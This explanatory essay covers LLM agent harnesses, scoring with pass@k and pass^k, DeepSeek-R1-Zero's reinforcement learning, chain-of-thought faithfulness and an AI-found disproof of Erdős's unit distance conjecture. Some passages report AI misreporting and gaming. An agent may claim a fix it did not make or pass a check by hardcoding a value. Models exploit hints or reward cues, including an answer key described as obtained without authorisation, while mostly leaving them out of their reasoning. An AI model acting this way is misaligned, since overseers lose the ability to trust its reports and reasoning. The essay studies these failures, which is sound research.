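# Multi-step reasoning in LLM agents, and the simple errors they still make

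## What an LLM agent is and how its tests are scored

Large language models (LLMs) can now solve mathematical problems that were open for decades, but the same models still miscount objects in a picture. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found this error in models from several companies.

Many LLMs now work as agents, which means they run in a loop. The model chooses an action, receives the result as new text, and repeats this until it stops. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the actions and supplies the text. When an agent makes a simple error, the cause may be the model or the text the harness gave it, and a test score usually does not show which.

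### Predicting the next token

An LLM takes a text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are short pieces of text, often words or parts of words, and the model represents each one as a number in a fixed vocabulary. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Developers first train the model on a huge collection of human writing, adjusting it to give a higher probability to the token that came next. Then they train it further to answer questions and to act.

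Because a model picks each token partly at random, it can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next, so a single run is weak evidence of what it can do. Every token in the text can also influence every later prediction, according to the primer *Context Engineering*, and this includes the tokens the model produced. An early mistake or a useful intermediate result therefore becomes part of the input for the rest of the answer.

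A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is text that a model writes for itself before it answers or acts. When a model has to add twelve amounts, for example, writing down running subtotals lets it do one small addition at a time instead of producing the whole sum at once.

### A wrong total in a spreadsheet

Suppose a user has a spreadsheet of twelve monthly expenses and asks an agent to correct the total, which looks too low. The user adds that April is negative because of a refund and should stay as it is. The total cell shows 4,410 instead of 4,800 because its formula stops at November and leaves out December's 390.

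Before the model does anything, the harness assembles a prompt for it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this step in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The prompt contains general instructions, a list of tools the model may request, rules on which folders it may change and when it must ask permission, and the name of the folder it is working in, followed by the user's message. For the spreadsheet, two tools would be enough, one to read cells and one to write to them.

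The model can only produce text, so it cannot open the file itself. Its first output might be a short reasoning trace (find out which cells the total covers) followed by a request to read the column with its formulas. The harness recognises the request, opens the file, appends the contents to the prompt and runs the model again on the whole text. The model can now note in its next trace that the formula's range ends one row early. It requests a change to the total cell, and the harness makes the change and appends a confirmation. A careful agent then reads the cell again to check the new total, which is 4,800, though careless agents skip this step. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool request.

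In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) describe this alternation of observing, reasoning and acting. They treat a reasoning trace as an action that neither changes the outside world nor returns an observation, but adds to the text from which the next step starts. They tested PaLM-540B, a Google model now long out of date. In one experiment, the model answered questions that required facts from several Wikipedia pages, either by reasoning alone or by alternating reasoning with lookups. The researchers then read 50 failed runs of each method. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures when the model only reasoned, and for none when it could look things up. But reasoning errors rose from 16% of the failures to 47% with lookups, including runs in which the model got stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions. Lookups did not improve overall accuracy on this test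 (27.4% with them, 29.4% without), but they did raise it on a fact-checking test, from 56.3% to 60.9%.

### What the harness keeps and what it drops

The model retains nothing of the task between calls, so Codex sends the full history every time. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, so the prompt keeps growing. Every model has a context window that limits this growth. Bolin defines the window as the maximum number of tokens the model can use in one call, input and output together.

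An agent might fill its context window by reading every sheet in a two-hundred-sheet workbook, though not by reading twelve rows of expenses. Problems can also start well before the window is full. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes "context rot", in which a model recalls information from its context less accurately as the number of tokens rises. The guide reports this decline for all models, though it is gradual and varies between them.

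The usual remedy is compaction. The harness has the model summarise the history, discards the original and continues from the summary. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps the summary plus the five files that the agent opened most recently. Anthropic warns that summarising too aggressively can lose details whose importance only becomes clear later. The remark about April is such a detail, since it is half a sentence in the first message and has no bearing on the total. If the summary reduces the request to "correct the totals in this workbook", the agent may later find a single negative expense and remove the minus sign. To the user, this looks like a failure to follow a plain instruction, but the instruction was no longer in the text that the model received.

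Some harnesses also let the agent write notes to a file outside the context window and read them later. This helps only if the agent included the remark about April in its notes.

An agent's score therefore depends on both the model and its harness, and the same model can do well in one harness and badly in another. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a test of an agent as a test of "the harness and the model working together".

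### Scoring a single attempt

Testers call one independent attempt at a task a rollout, or a trial. They can grade what the agent wrote during the attempt or the final state of the file or database it worked on. The two may not match. For example, an agent may report that it has corrected a spreadsheet total when the cell still shows the old value, 4,410. Tests of agents therefore often check the final state.

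Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) did this for customer service in *τ-bench*. Their agents dealt with simulated shoppers and airline passengers, and a program compared the final database with the single correct result. The method is fast and requires little judgment, but the researchers acknowledge that an agent can pass after issuing a refund without the explicit customer confirmation that the shop's rules require. In the spreadsheet, an agent that types 4,800 over the formula would pass a check on the value, but the total would be wrong again as soon as somebody changed an amount.

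A grader can also mark a good solution as a failure. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task in a successor to τ-bench because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better solution than the expected one.

### Scoring repeated attempts

Let p be the chance that an agent succeeds at a task on one attempt, and suppose that it makes k attempts, each independent of the others. Two measures summarise the result:

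- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds
- pass^k = p^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed

Pass@k and pass^k are equal for one attempt but diverge quickly as k grows. If p = 0.9 and k = 4, the chance that all four attempts fail is 0.1⁴ = 0.0001, so pass@4 is 0.9999. The chance that all four succeed is 0.9⁴, so pass^4 is about 0.656. The agent is nearly certain to solve the task at least once in four tries, but it also has about a one in three chance of failing at least once.

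Whether pass@k or pass^k is the more useful measure depends on whether anyone can tell a good attempt from a bad one. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used pass@k for short programs in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, and they note that it amounts to letting an oracle pick the best of k samples. Such an oracle exists for programs with automatic tests and for proofs that a computer can verify, so ninety-nine failed attempts use only computing time. But a customer whose refund goes wrong isn't helped if three other runs would have handled it correctly. Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced pass^k, which measures how often all k attempts succeed, for tasks like this.

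Both formulas apply to one task at a time, and putting a benchmark's average score into them gives misleading results. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks in τ-bench on a single attempt. If every task had had that success rate, the chance of eight successes in a row would have been 0.61^8, about 2%. Yao and colleagues measured roughly 25%, because the model solved some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. In the programming results, using the average instead overestimates the chance that at least one sample succeeds. OpenAI's 2021 model, also named Codex, solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred. If every problem had had a 28.8% success rate, a hundred samples would have solved practically all of them. But the success rate on one of the published examples was 0.5%, which gives only a 39% chance of at least one success in a hundred samples.

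Average accuracy doesn't show whether an agent fails at random or always on the same tasks. An agent with a 90% chance of solving each task has the same average score as one that always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth. On pass^4, which requires all four attempts at a task to succeed, the first agent scores 0.656 and the second 0.9. On pass@4, which requires only one success in four attempts, the first scores 0.9999 and the second still scores 0.9. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object to average accuracy for this reason, arguing that an agent that fails on known tasks is much easier to work with than one that fails at random. They evaluated 15 models released over two years and found that reliability, measured by consistency, robustness and predictability, had improved far less than accuracy.

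The independence of the runs is also an assumption. Repeated runs may share a badly worded prompt or some stored state, and then they tend to succeed or fail together. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that such shared conditions can only push pass^k above p^k, and it recommends treating a large difference as a warning that the runs are not independent.

Testers don't know p, the true chance that a single attempt succeeds, so they estimate pass^k from n attempts. They count the c correct ones and compute the share of all possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt is correct. With five successes in six attempts, there are 15 ways to choose four, and five of them leave out the failure, so the estimate of pass^4 is one third. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power would give 0.48, but that method overestimates pass^4 on average.

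### Lacking an ability and failing to use it

A model that gets the spreadsheet right in five runs out of six can evidently do the task, but not consistently. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, treats a large gap between pass@k and pass^k as a sign that the model can sometimes complete a task but not dependably.

Guessing by coin flip on a yes-or-no question gives a pass@4 of 0.94, so one success in four attempts shows very little when guessing is easy, though it shows a great deal when the answer is a long proof. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) cautions that pass@k neither predicts nor sets a limit on the single-attempt success rate that a model could reach with further training.

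Repeated failure is also ambiguous. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a task in all of a hundred attempts, the task is most likely broken. The model may also have the ability but be unable to show it in the format the test requires. Psychologists and linguists have long separated competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, what someone does on a given occasion. In 1965, Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's knowledge of grammar from the speaker's actual use of language. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the distinction to LLMs with the example of two students, one who passes an exam by cheating and one who knows the material but fails from anxiety. The paper argues that researchers readily suspect a model of passing a test without the ability it is meant to measure, but seldom consider that a model might have the ability and still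 fail.

### Errors a person would avoid, and the word "jagged"

The best evidence that a person would avoid an error is a measured human success rate on the same task. VentureBeat, reporting on Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, says people scored about 90% on a clock-reading test with 180 clock designs. Google's Gemini Deep Think, which had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scored 50.1% in 2025. People still misread about one clock in ten, so "avoid" has to mean "usually avoid". Where nobody has tested people on the task, as with the refund in April, the claim is a judgement and needs to be labelled as one. Measured comparisons can also be unequal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, notes that human participants may get instructions and practice rounds that models don't.

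The common word for this unevenness is "jagged". O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence*, traces it to a September 2023 paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues on consultants who worked with GPT-4. The paper describes a "jagged technological frontier", with some tasks inside AI's reach and others that seem similarly difficult outside it. According to MIT Sloan, consultants who used AI on a task outside the frontier did 19 percentage points worse than those who did not, and even highly skilled workers could not easily see where the frontier was. In July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote of "jagged intelligence", citing a leading model that wrongly answered whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, replied with a link to it, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across the phrase before.

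People also have uneven abilities, so Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call a model jagged only where its strengths and weaknesses differ from the human pattern. In their example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics contest and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored above average on both, by 2.29 and 0.47 standard deviations. The contest average comes from an expert group, though, so the scores on the two tests are not on quite the same scale.

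## How training on checkable answers produced long reasoning: DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that had learned to write long reasoning traces by trial and error. The researchers started from a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and had it attempt questions with known answers. A program checked each final answer, and training then made the successful attempts more likely. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version published in Nature that September, reports that the model's score on a mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. An outside researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* calls the model "quite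 influential". Reasoning models have since settled open problems in mathematics.

### A reward for the answer and none for the reasoning

The base model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. DeepSeek had trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Developers usually show such a model worked answers to imitate before reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues skipped that stage because they suspected that human solutions would limit what the model could try. They argue that written solutions often leave out the checking and rethinking that a model would need to learn.

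The prompt instructed the model to give its reasoning and then its answer, each between a pair of markers, and included no advice on how to reason. The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. To score accuracy, a program compared a mathematical result with the known one or ran the model's code against a set of tests. To earn the format reward, the model had to put its reasoning between the right markers. A correct answer therefore earned the same reward whether the derivation was sound or faulty.

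Guo and colleagues chose not to have a second neural network score the reasoning, because a model in training tends to find outputs that such a network scores too highly. In one run described in their supplement, which used a learned reward for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while results on programming problems fell.

The training questions covered mathematics (26,000), programming (17,000 contest problems and 8,000 bugs to fix), science (22,000, all multiple choice) and logic (15,000). DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to check whether a proof is correct. Some researchers suspect that this dependence on automatic checks is one reason models' abilities are so uneven.

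Only the reinforcement learning stage did without worked solutions. According to the supplement, the base model's training text already included many reasoning traces, and some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The researchers say this exposure allowed the base model to produce plausible candidate solutions, and reinforcement learning could then identify the good ones.

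### Four attempts at one question

DeepSeek's update rule has the name group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model makes a group of attempts at the same question, and each attempt i receives a score, its advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for the attempt, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the rewards in the group. Suppose the model makes four attempts, all in the required format, and only one is right. The format reward is the same for all four and cancels out, which leaves rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25. The squared deviations are 0.5625 for the right attempt and 0.0625 for each wrong one. These average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is about 0.433. The right attempt scores (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong attempt scores (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

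The update adjusts the parameters to make attempts with a positive score more probable and those with a negative score less probable. Because the score applies to the whole attempt, the update reinforces a pointless detour in the right attempt along with the step that solved the problem. This should mostly even out over many questions, since pointless detours also occur in wrong attempts.

Rare successes score higher than common ones. If three of the four attempts are right, each of them scores only +0.58, and the failure scores −1.73. If all four fail, every reward equals the mean, so all the scores are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

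GRPO keeps the model from changing too fast in two ways. It limits how much a change in an attempt's probability can count within one update, and it applies a penalty that grows as the model moves away from a reference copy of itself. For R1-Zero, the researchers replaced the reference copy with the current model every 400 steps, so the model could still move far from its starting point over a long run. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network to predict the eventual reward from each point in the text. GRPO doesn't use this second network, whose prediction is difficult for long traces because the model may later retract what it wrote.

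In each training step, R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, which comes to about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. The run took 512 graphics processors about 198 hours, at a rental cost of $202,000 according to the supplement. That figure excludes training the base model.

### Longer traces and second thoughts

The 15.6% and 77.9% are average single-attempt scores on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised the final score to 86.7%. Human competitors averaged 37.8%. The contest took place before the base model's training data ended in July 2024, so the data could have included solutions. DeepSeek removed passages that shared ten-token sequences with test questions, but the researchers concede that this would miss a paraphrase. R1-Zero's 88.1% on the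 2024 Chinese high-school olympiad is better evidence because that contest was held after the data ended.

The gains were largest on hard problems. On a standard set of contest problems graded from 1 to 5 in difficulty, accuracy on level 5 rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy on levels 1 to 3 reached 90–95% early and stayed there.

The traces grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not depend on length. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains this growth by the update rule. If longer attempts are right more often, they have a positive score on average, so training makes them more common. The same pressure could teach a model to write at length about questions that don't need it, and Guo and colleagues report overthinking on simple questions.

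At least some of the late growth in length depended on a decision by Guo and colleagues, although they attribute the growth to "intrinsic adaptation" alone. At step 8,200, they raised the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and they report that both length and accuracy jumped at that point.

The model used some of the extra length to check its work and try other approaches. The researchers counted words such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "wrong", which became five to seven times as frequent over the training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000, around the time the researchers raised the length limit. These counts are a rough measure, because longer traces contain more of every word.

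The paper's best-known example comes from an intermediate version of the model, which had to add up the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squared both sides twice and reached a fourth-degree equation. Then it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the original equation. The new attempt also began by squaring both sides. Going back is useful when solving a problem, but a model may announce an insight without having one.

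R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore added several training stages for its public model, DeepSeek-R1. The first used thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.

### Selecting abilities or adding them

A rise from 15.6% to 77.9% could mean that the model learned to solve new problems, or that the base model already solved most of the same problems occasionally and training made it solve them regularly. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these possibilities by comparing pass@k over large numbers of attempts.

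A hypothetical example shows how pass@k can do this. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems on 5% of attempts, while a trained model solves eight of them every time and the other two never. On a single attempt, the base model scores 5% and the trained model 80%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model scores almost 100% and the trained model still 80%.

Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning, using the same prompts and sampling settings for both. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them at some k in the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. When they trained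 a model themselves, its single-attempt accuracy on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but its pass@256 fell.

They also checked whether the base models had guessed the answers. They read every trace that ended in the right answer for the grade-school problems that the base model solved, but in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model produced at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024 the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, which is too few problems to conclude much. Programming problems are harder to solve by luck because the code has to pass a whole set of tests, and the curves crossed there as well.

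The base model could also solve nearly all the AIME 2024 problems that the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes the base model's good solutions easier to sample, but creates no new ones and loses some rare ones. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a stronger model's traces, gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces scored higher than its base model at every k.

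The finding is about the smaller, shorter training runs that outside researchers could examine. The study did not test R1-Zero, which is about twenty times the size of the study's largest model.

### Longer training and graded reasoning

One reply is that those runs stopped too early. Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a model for longer on a wider range of tasks and reported that it developed new reasoning patterns. Wen and colleagues note that Liu's group acknowledged some loss in pass@k, so the result isn't a conclusive refutation. Still, R1-Zero's training was more like ProRL's than like that of most of the models Yue and colleagues tested. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps on four kinds of question and regularly reset its reference copy, whereas one of the programming models in Yue's comparison trained for 832 steps.

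Wen and colleagues object to the measure because it counts lucky guesses as successes. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing uniformly at random would have about a 23% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 tries. A base model guesses far better than that. Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt as successful only if its reasoning was also correct, and called the resulting measure CoT-Pass@K.

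Grading so many traces by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers used a smaller reasoning model to grade each one several times. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as k increased, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning was graded too, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 for every k up to 1,024. Its advantage was less clear on two easier sets of problems, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

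They also give a mathematical reason why rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that unsound reasoning does. In a large group of attempts, sound reasoning has a positive average score whenever α exceeds β. If 20% of attempts are sound, with α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the average reward is 0.26 and the standard deviation is about 0.44. Sound attempts then score +1.46 on average and unsound ones −0.36, so training makes the sound ones more common.

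Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the argument depends on its assumption. When a flawed habit happens to give right answers, the update reinforces it. By the end of their training run, the model answered nearly all the easier training questions correctly, but a substantial share of those correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

The result from Wen and colleagues is hard to reconcile fully with the hand checks by Yue and colleagues. Yue's group found valid base-model derivations for most of the hard problems they read, but they read few AIME problems. Wen's group checked far more traces, but used a grader that can be wrong. That grader was trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, so it may be more likely to accept reasoning in a similar style.

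### Questions on which every attempt fails

The update rule gives a reason to expect Yue's result from standard training. When every attempt at a question fails, all the scores are zero, but a model would have to learn from these questions to go beyond its base model. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, built a training method around this problem. They gave a model 256 attempts at each question and sorted the questions by how many attempts the first success took. Then they selected ten questions that the model rarely solved and ten that it had just failed to solve, showed it a teacher's solutions to these, and went back to reinforcement learning. They repeated this cycle three times.

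Across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, standard reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points from the starting models' level. The new method raised it by 9.8 points. It used a teacher's solutions, though only a few, so the experiment doesn't show that rewards alone would have been enough.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from such training, reports a small result that agrees with the figure for standard training. With 64 attempts per problem, a base model solved 20 of 30 problems and the trained model solved 19. The trained model solved none of the ten problems that the base model had failed. The developers cancelled a planned longer run because of this result, though they note that they never tried the *ProRL* recipe.

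*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) cites two further findings that support the selection explanation. Karan and Du matched the performance of trained models without any training, by resampling from the base model in a way that favours answers to which it assigns high probability. Venhoff and colleagues found that directions associated with reasoning already exist in a base model's internal activity, and that later training teaches the model when to use them. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) lists work in which Qwen2.5-Math, a relative of several models in these studies, improved even when the rewards were spurious. Gains in that family may therefore be weak evidence of what models learn from correct rewards.

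The best evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model something new comes from artificial tasks, where researchers control what the model knows beforehand. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues, who taught models separate functions, such as f and g, but held back the combination f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine the functions, and the skill carried over to new settings. In Qu's own experiments with three small models, models that carried out every separate step reliably could still fail to improve if they never produced a complete solution during training. After a little training on combinations, enough for an occasional success, they improved substantially with reinforcement learning.

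Qu concludes that the dispute has no single answer because the effect depends on what the base model can already do. This fits most of the evidence. Yue's models could already produce complete solutions, and training made those more frequent. Yuan's models had the component skills but had not practised combining them. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning can help create an ability, but attributes the new ability to a larger system that combines rewards with search, interaction or new information.

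The distinction between selecting and creating also becomes less useful as solutions get longer. If a base model gets each step of a fifty-step argument right half the time, it would complete the argument about once in 10^15 attempts. A trained model that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete it in about 60% of attempts. In practice, nobody could have obtained the full argument from the base model, even though it was always possible and training strictly only changed its probability. Pass@256 can't distinguish an argument this rare from an impossible one, because the base model would fail all 256 attempts in either case.

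### Influences that a trace leaves out

If training rewards only the answer, a reasoning trace can be useful without accurately describing how the model reached that answer. Researchers call a trace faithful if it mentions the factors that influenced the answer. Faithfulness matters to anyone who hopes to supervise a model by reading its reasoning.

Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested this by giving a model the same multiple-choice question twice, once plain and once with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its trace acknowledged the hint. The six kinds of hint included an expert's supposed opinion and an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. Young (2026) summarises the results in *Lie to Me*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases in which the hint had changed its answer,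 and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The traces that omitted the hint were longer than the ones that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

Chen and colleagues also tried further reinforcement learning on answers, which made the traces only modestly more faithful before the improvement levelled off. When they trained models in settings where a hint revealed how to earn a reward, the models learned to use the hint but mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

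Young repeated the hint test on twelve open-weight models, several of them from late 2025 or early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions with and without hints, for a total of 41,832 runs, and switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases overall. A Claude model then judged whether the trace openly relied on the hint. The acknowledgement rate averaged 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was only weakly related to model size.

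Models acknowledged some kinds of hint far more often than others. They acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% of those quoting a Stanford professor, and 35.5% of those presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation. Young also cites Cornish and Rogers's study of DeepSeek-R1 on logic puzzles, in which the model reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

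Young's higher average does not prove that newer models are more honest, because DeepSeek-R1, the one model in both studies, also scored higher in Young's test (74.8%) than in Chen's (39%). Young suggests that his more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement explain the gap. The choice of judge also affects the scores. For Qwen3.5-27B, the Claude judge found acknowledgement in 68.3% of cases, while a combination of keyword matching and three other models found it in 98.9%. Comparisons within Young's study are safer, and there DeepSeek's newer model scored higher than R1.

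Many traces also contained information that was missing from the final answers. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its traces and none of its answers. Someone who reads only an agent's final report would miss most of these mentions.

R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, whereas R1 often writes "I" because DeepSeek chose training examples in that style for the benefit of users. DeepSeek warns in the supplement that R1's vivid reasoning mainly reflects these design choices and might lead people to trust the model more than they should.

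### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Hint experiments can show that a trace left something out, but not what the model did instead. To find that out, researchers have to examine the computation inside the network. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They divided the model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, and graphed how the features influenced one another and the next token.

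In one test, the model had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It immediately answered "Austin", without writing out any reasoning. Inside the network, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin. To test whether the middle step mattered, the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This showed that it had reasoned in two steps. The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so a remembered association seems to have contributed too.

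The model's explanation of how it added did not match its computation. When it added 36 and 59, one path through the network estimated the size of the sum while another worked out that a 6 and a 9 must give a last digit of 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and carrying the 1. A plausible reason is that the model learned to explain addition from human explanations but learned to add by predicting the results of sums, and nothing in that training requires the two to agree.

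Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The model could also finish these tasks without writing anything down. In a long calculation, later steps build on the trace, so the trace can help produce the answer even if it omits some other influences. Lanham and colleagues tested this by cutting Claude models' traces short or inserting mistakes into them. The final answer depended on the trace much more for some tasks than for others.

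## A long argument that experts did not expect: the unit distance conjecture

An OpenAI model has disproved a conjecture about points in a plane that Paul Erdős made in 1946. OpenAI (2026) announced the result on 20 May and described the system as a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics or set up for this problem. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart. He believed the number could grow only slightly faster than n, and most experts agreed. The model found arrangements with many more pairs by using algebraic number theory, a subject far from the usual tools for such problems.

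### Counting pairs on a grid

Three points at the corners of a triangle with sides of length one make three pairs of points one unit apart. A fourth point can complete a second such triangle on one of the sides, which makes five pairs. With five points the maximum is seven, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths*. The exact maximum soon becomes too hard to find as points are added, so mathematicians study how fast it grows.

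If n points lie in a row, one unit apart, they form n − 1 pairs at distance one. A square grid with unit spacing has about 2n such pairs, because most points have four neighbours at distance one and each pair involves two points. Erdős improved on this by shrinking the grid. If the spacing is 1/5, a point five steps to the right is one unit away, and so is a point three steps across and four steps up, because 3² + 4² = 5². Most points in a large grid then have 12 neighbours at distance one instead of four. A spacing of 1/√65 gives 16, since 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7².

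The partners also lie more steps away, so more of them fall outside the grid. On a 16-by-16 grid, a spacing of 1/5 gives 976 pairs at unit distance, while a spacing of 1/√65 gives only 912. The finer spacing produces more pairs only on a larger grid.

A point has many partners when the squared distance in grid steps is a product of primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Each new prime doubles the number of partners: 5 gives 8, 5 × 13 gives 16, and 5 × 13 × 17 gives 32. But each new prime is larger than the last, so each doubling requires a bigger increase in the size of the grid. The best grids therefore make about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, for a constant c. Since log log n grows without limit, though extremely slowly, the exponent falls towards 1.

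Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better than the grid, so the maximum number of pairs would be n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that tends to zero as n grows. The best proven upper bound, which Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter established in 1984, is much higher, at a constant times n^(4/3). Finding arrangements of ever more points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for some fixed δ above zero, would disprove the conjecture. There was good reason to doubt that such arrangements existed, since nobody had beaten the grid in 80 years and mathematicians had proved the conjecture for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane.

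### The prompt, the answer and the published trace

OpenAI was testing the model on a collection of Erdős's problems. OpenAI's proof paper, *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, includes the AI-written prompt. The prompt required a proof or disproof of the conjecture, did not indicate which was right, and ruled out partial progress. An automatic grading system checked the answer first, and people examined it only after the grader had reported high confidence that it was correct. Outside number theorists then confirmed the proof.

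OpenAI later measured how often the model solves the problem. According to Understanding AI's reading of the company's chart, it succeeds about half the time with the largest token budget. Experts can check a proof, so the relevant measure here is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper by nine outside mathematicians, the number theorist Melanie Matchett Wood cautions that a published success doesn't show how often models have claimed a proof and been wrong.

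The proof paper includes the model's final answer word for word, but OpenAI has not published the raw reasoning trace. It has released a 125-page "rewritten summary" titled *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*. The summary shows which ideas came up and roughly in what order, but it is poor evidence of how long the model spent on each idea or how it worded its thoughts. Even a raw trace can leave out influences on the answer.

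According to this summary, the model first looked for a loophole in the wording and checked whether known theorems already settled the question. It then tried several constructions. In one, it took d arrows of length one and placed a point at the sum of each subset of them. This gives n = 2^d points, each at distance one from d others, and so ½ n log₂ n pairs, fewer than Erdős's grid gives. It also considered arithmetic in finite number systems, where the count can reach the n^(4/3) scale, but found no way to transfer those examples to the real plane.

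The model turned to number theory on page 6. It had noted that the best arrangements can always have coordinates that solve polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients, though the equations might have an enormous degree. It first treated the degree as an obstacle to proving the conjecture, then suggested that it might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples".

A quick estimate two pages later gave almost n² pairs. The model rejected this because it exceeded the n^(4/3) upper bound, and looked for what the estimate had left out. On page 9 it described roughly what it would need: an infinite sequence of number systems in which a fixed prime keeps splitting into more factors while a certain measure of complexity stays bounded. But it had no ready-made theorem for such a construction and went back to other ideas.

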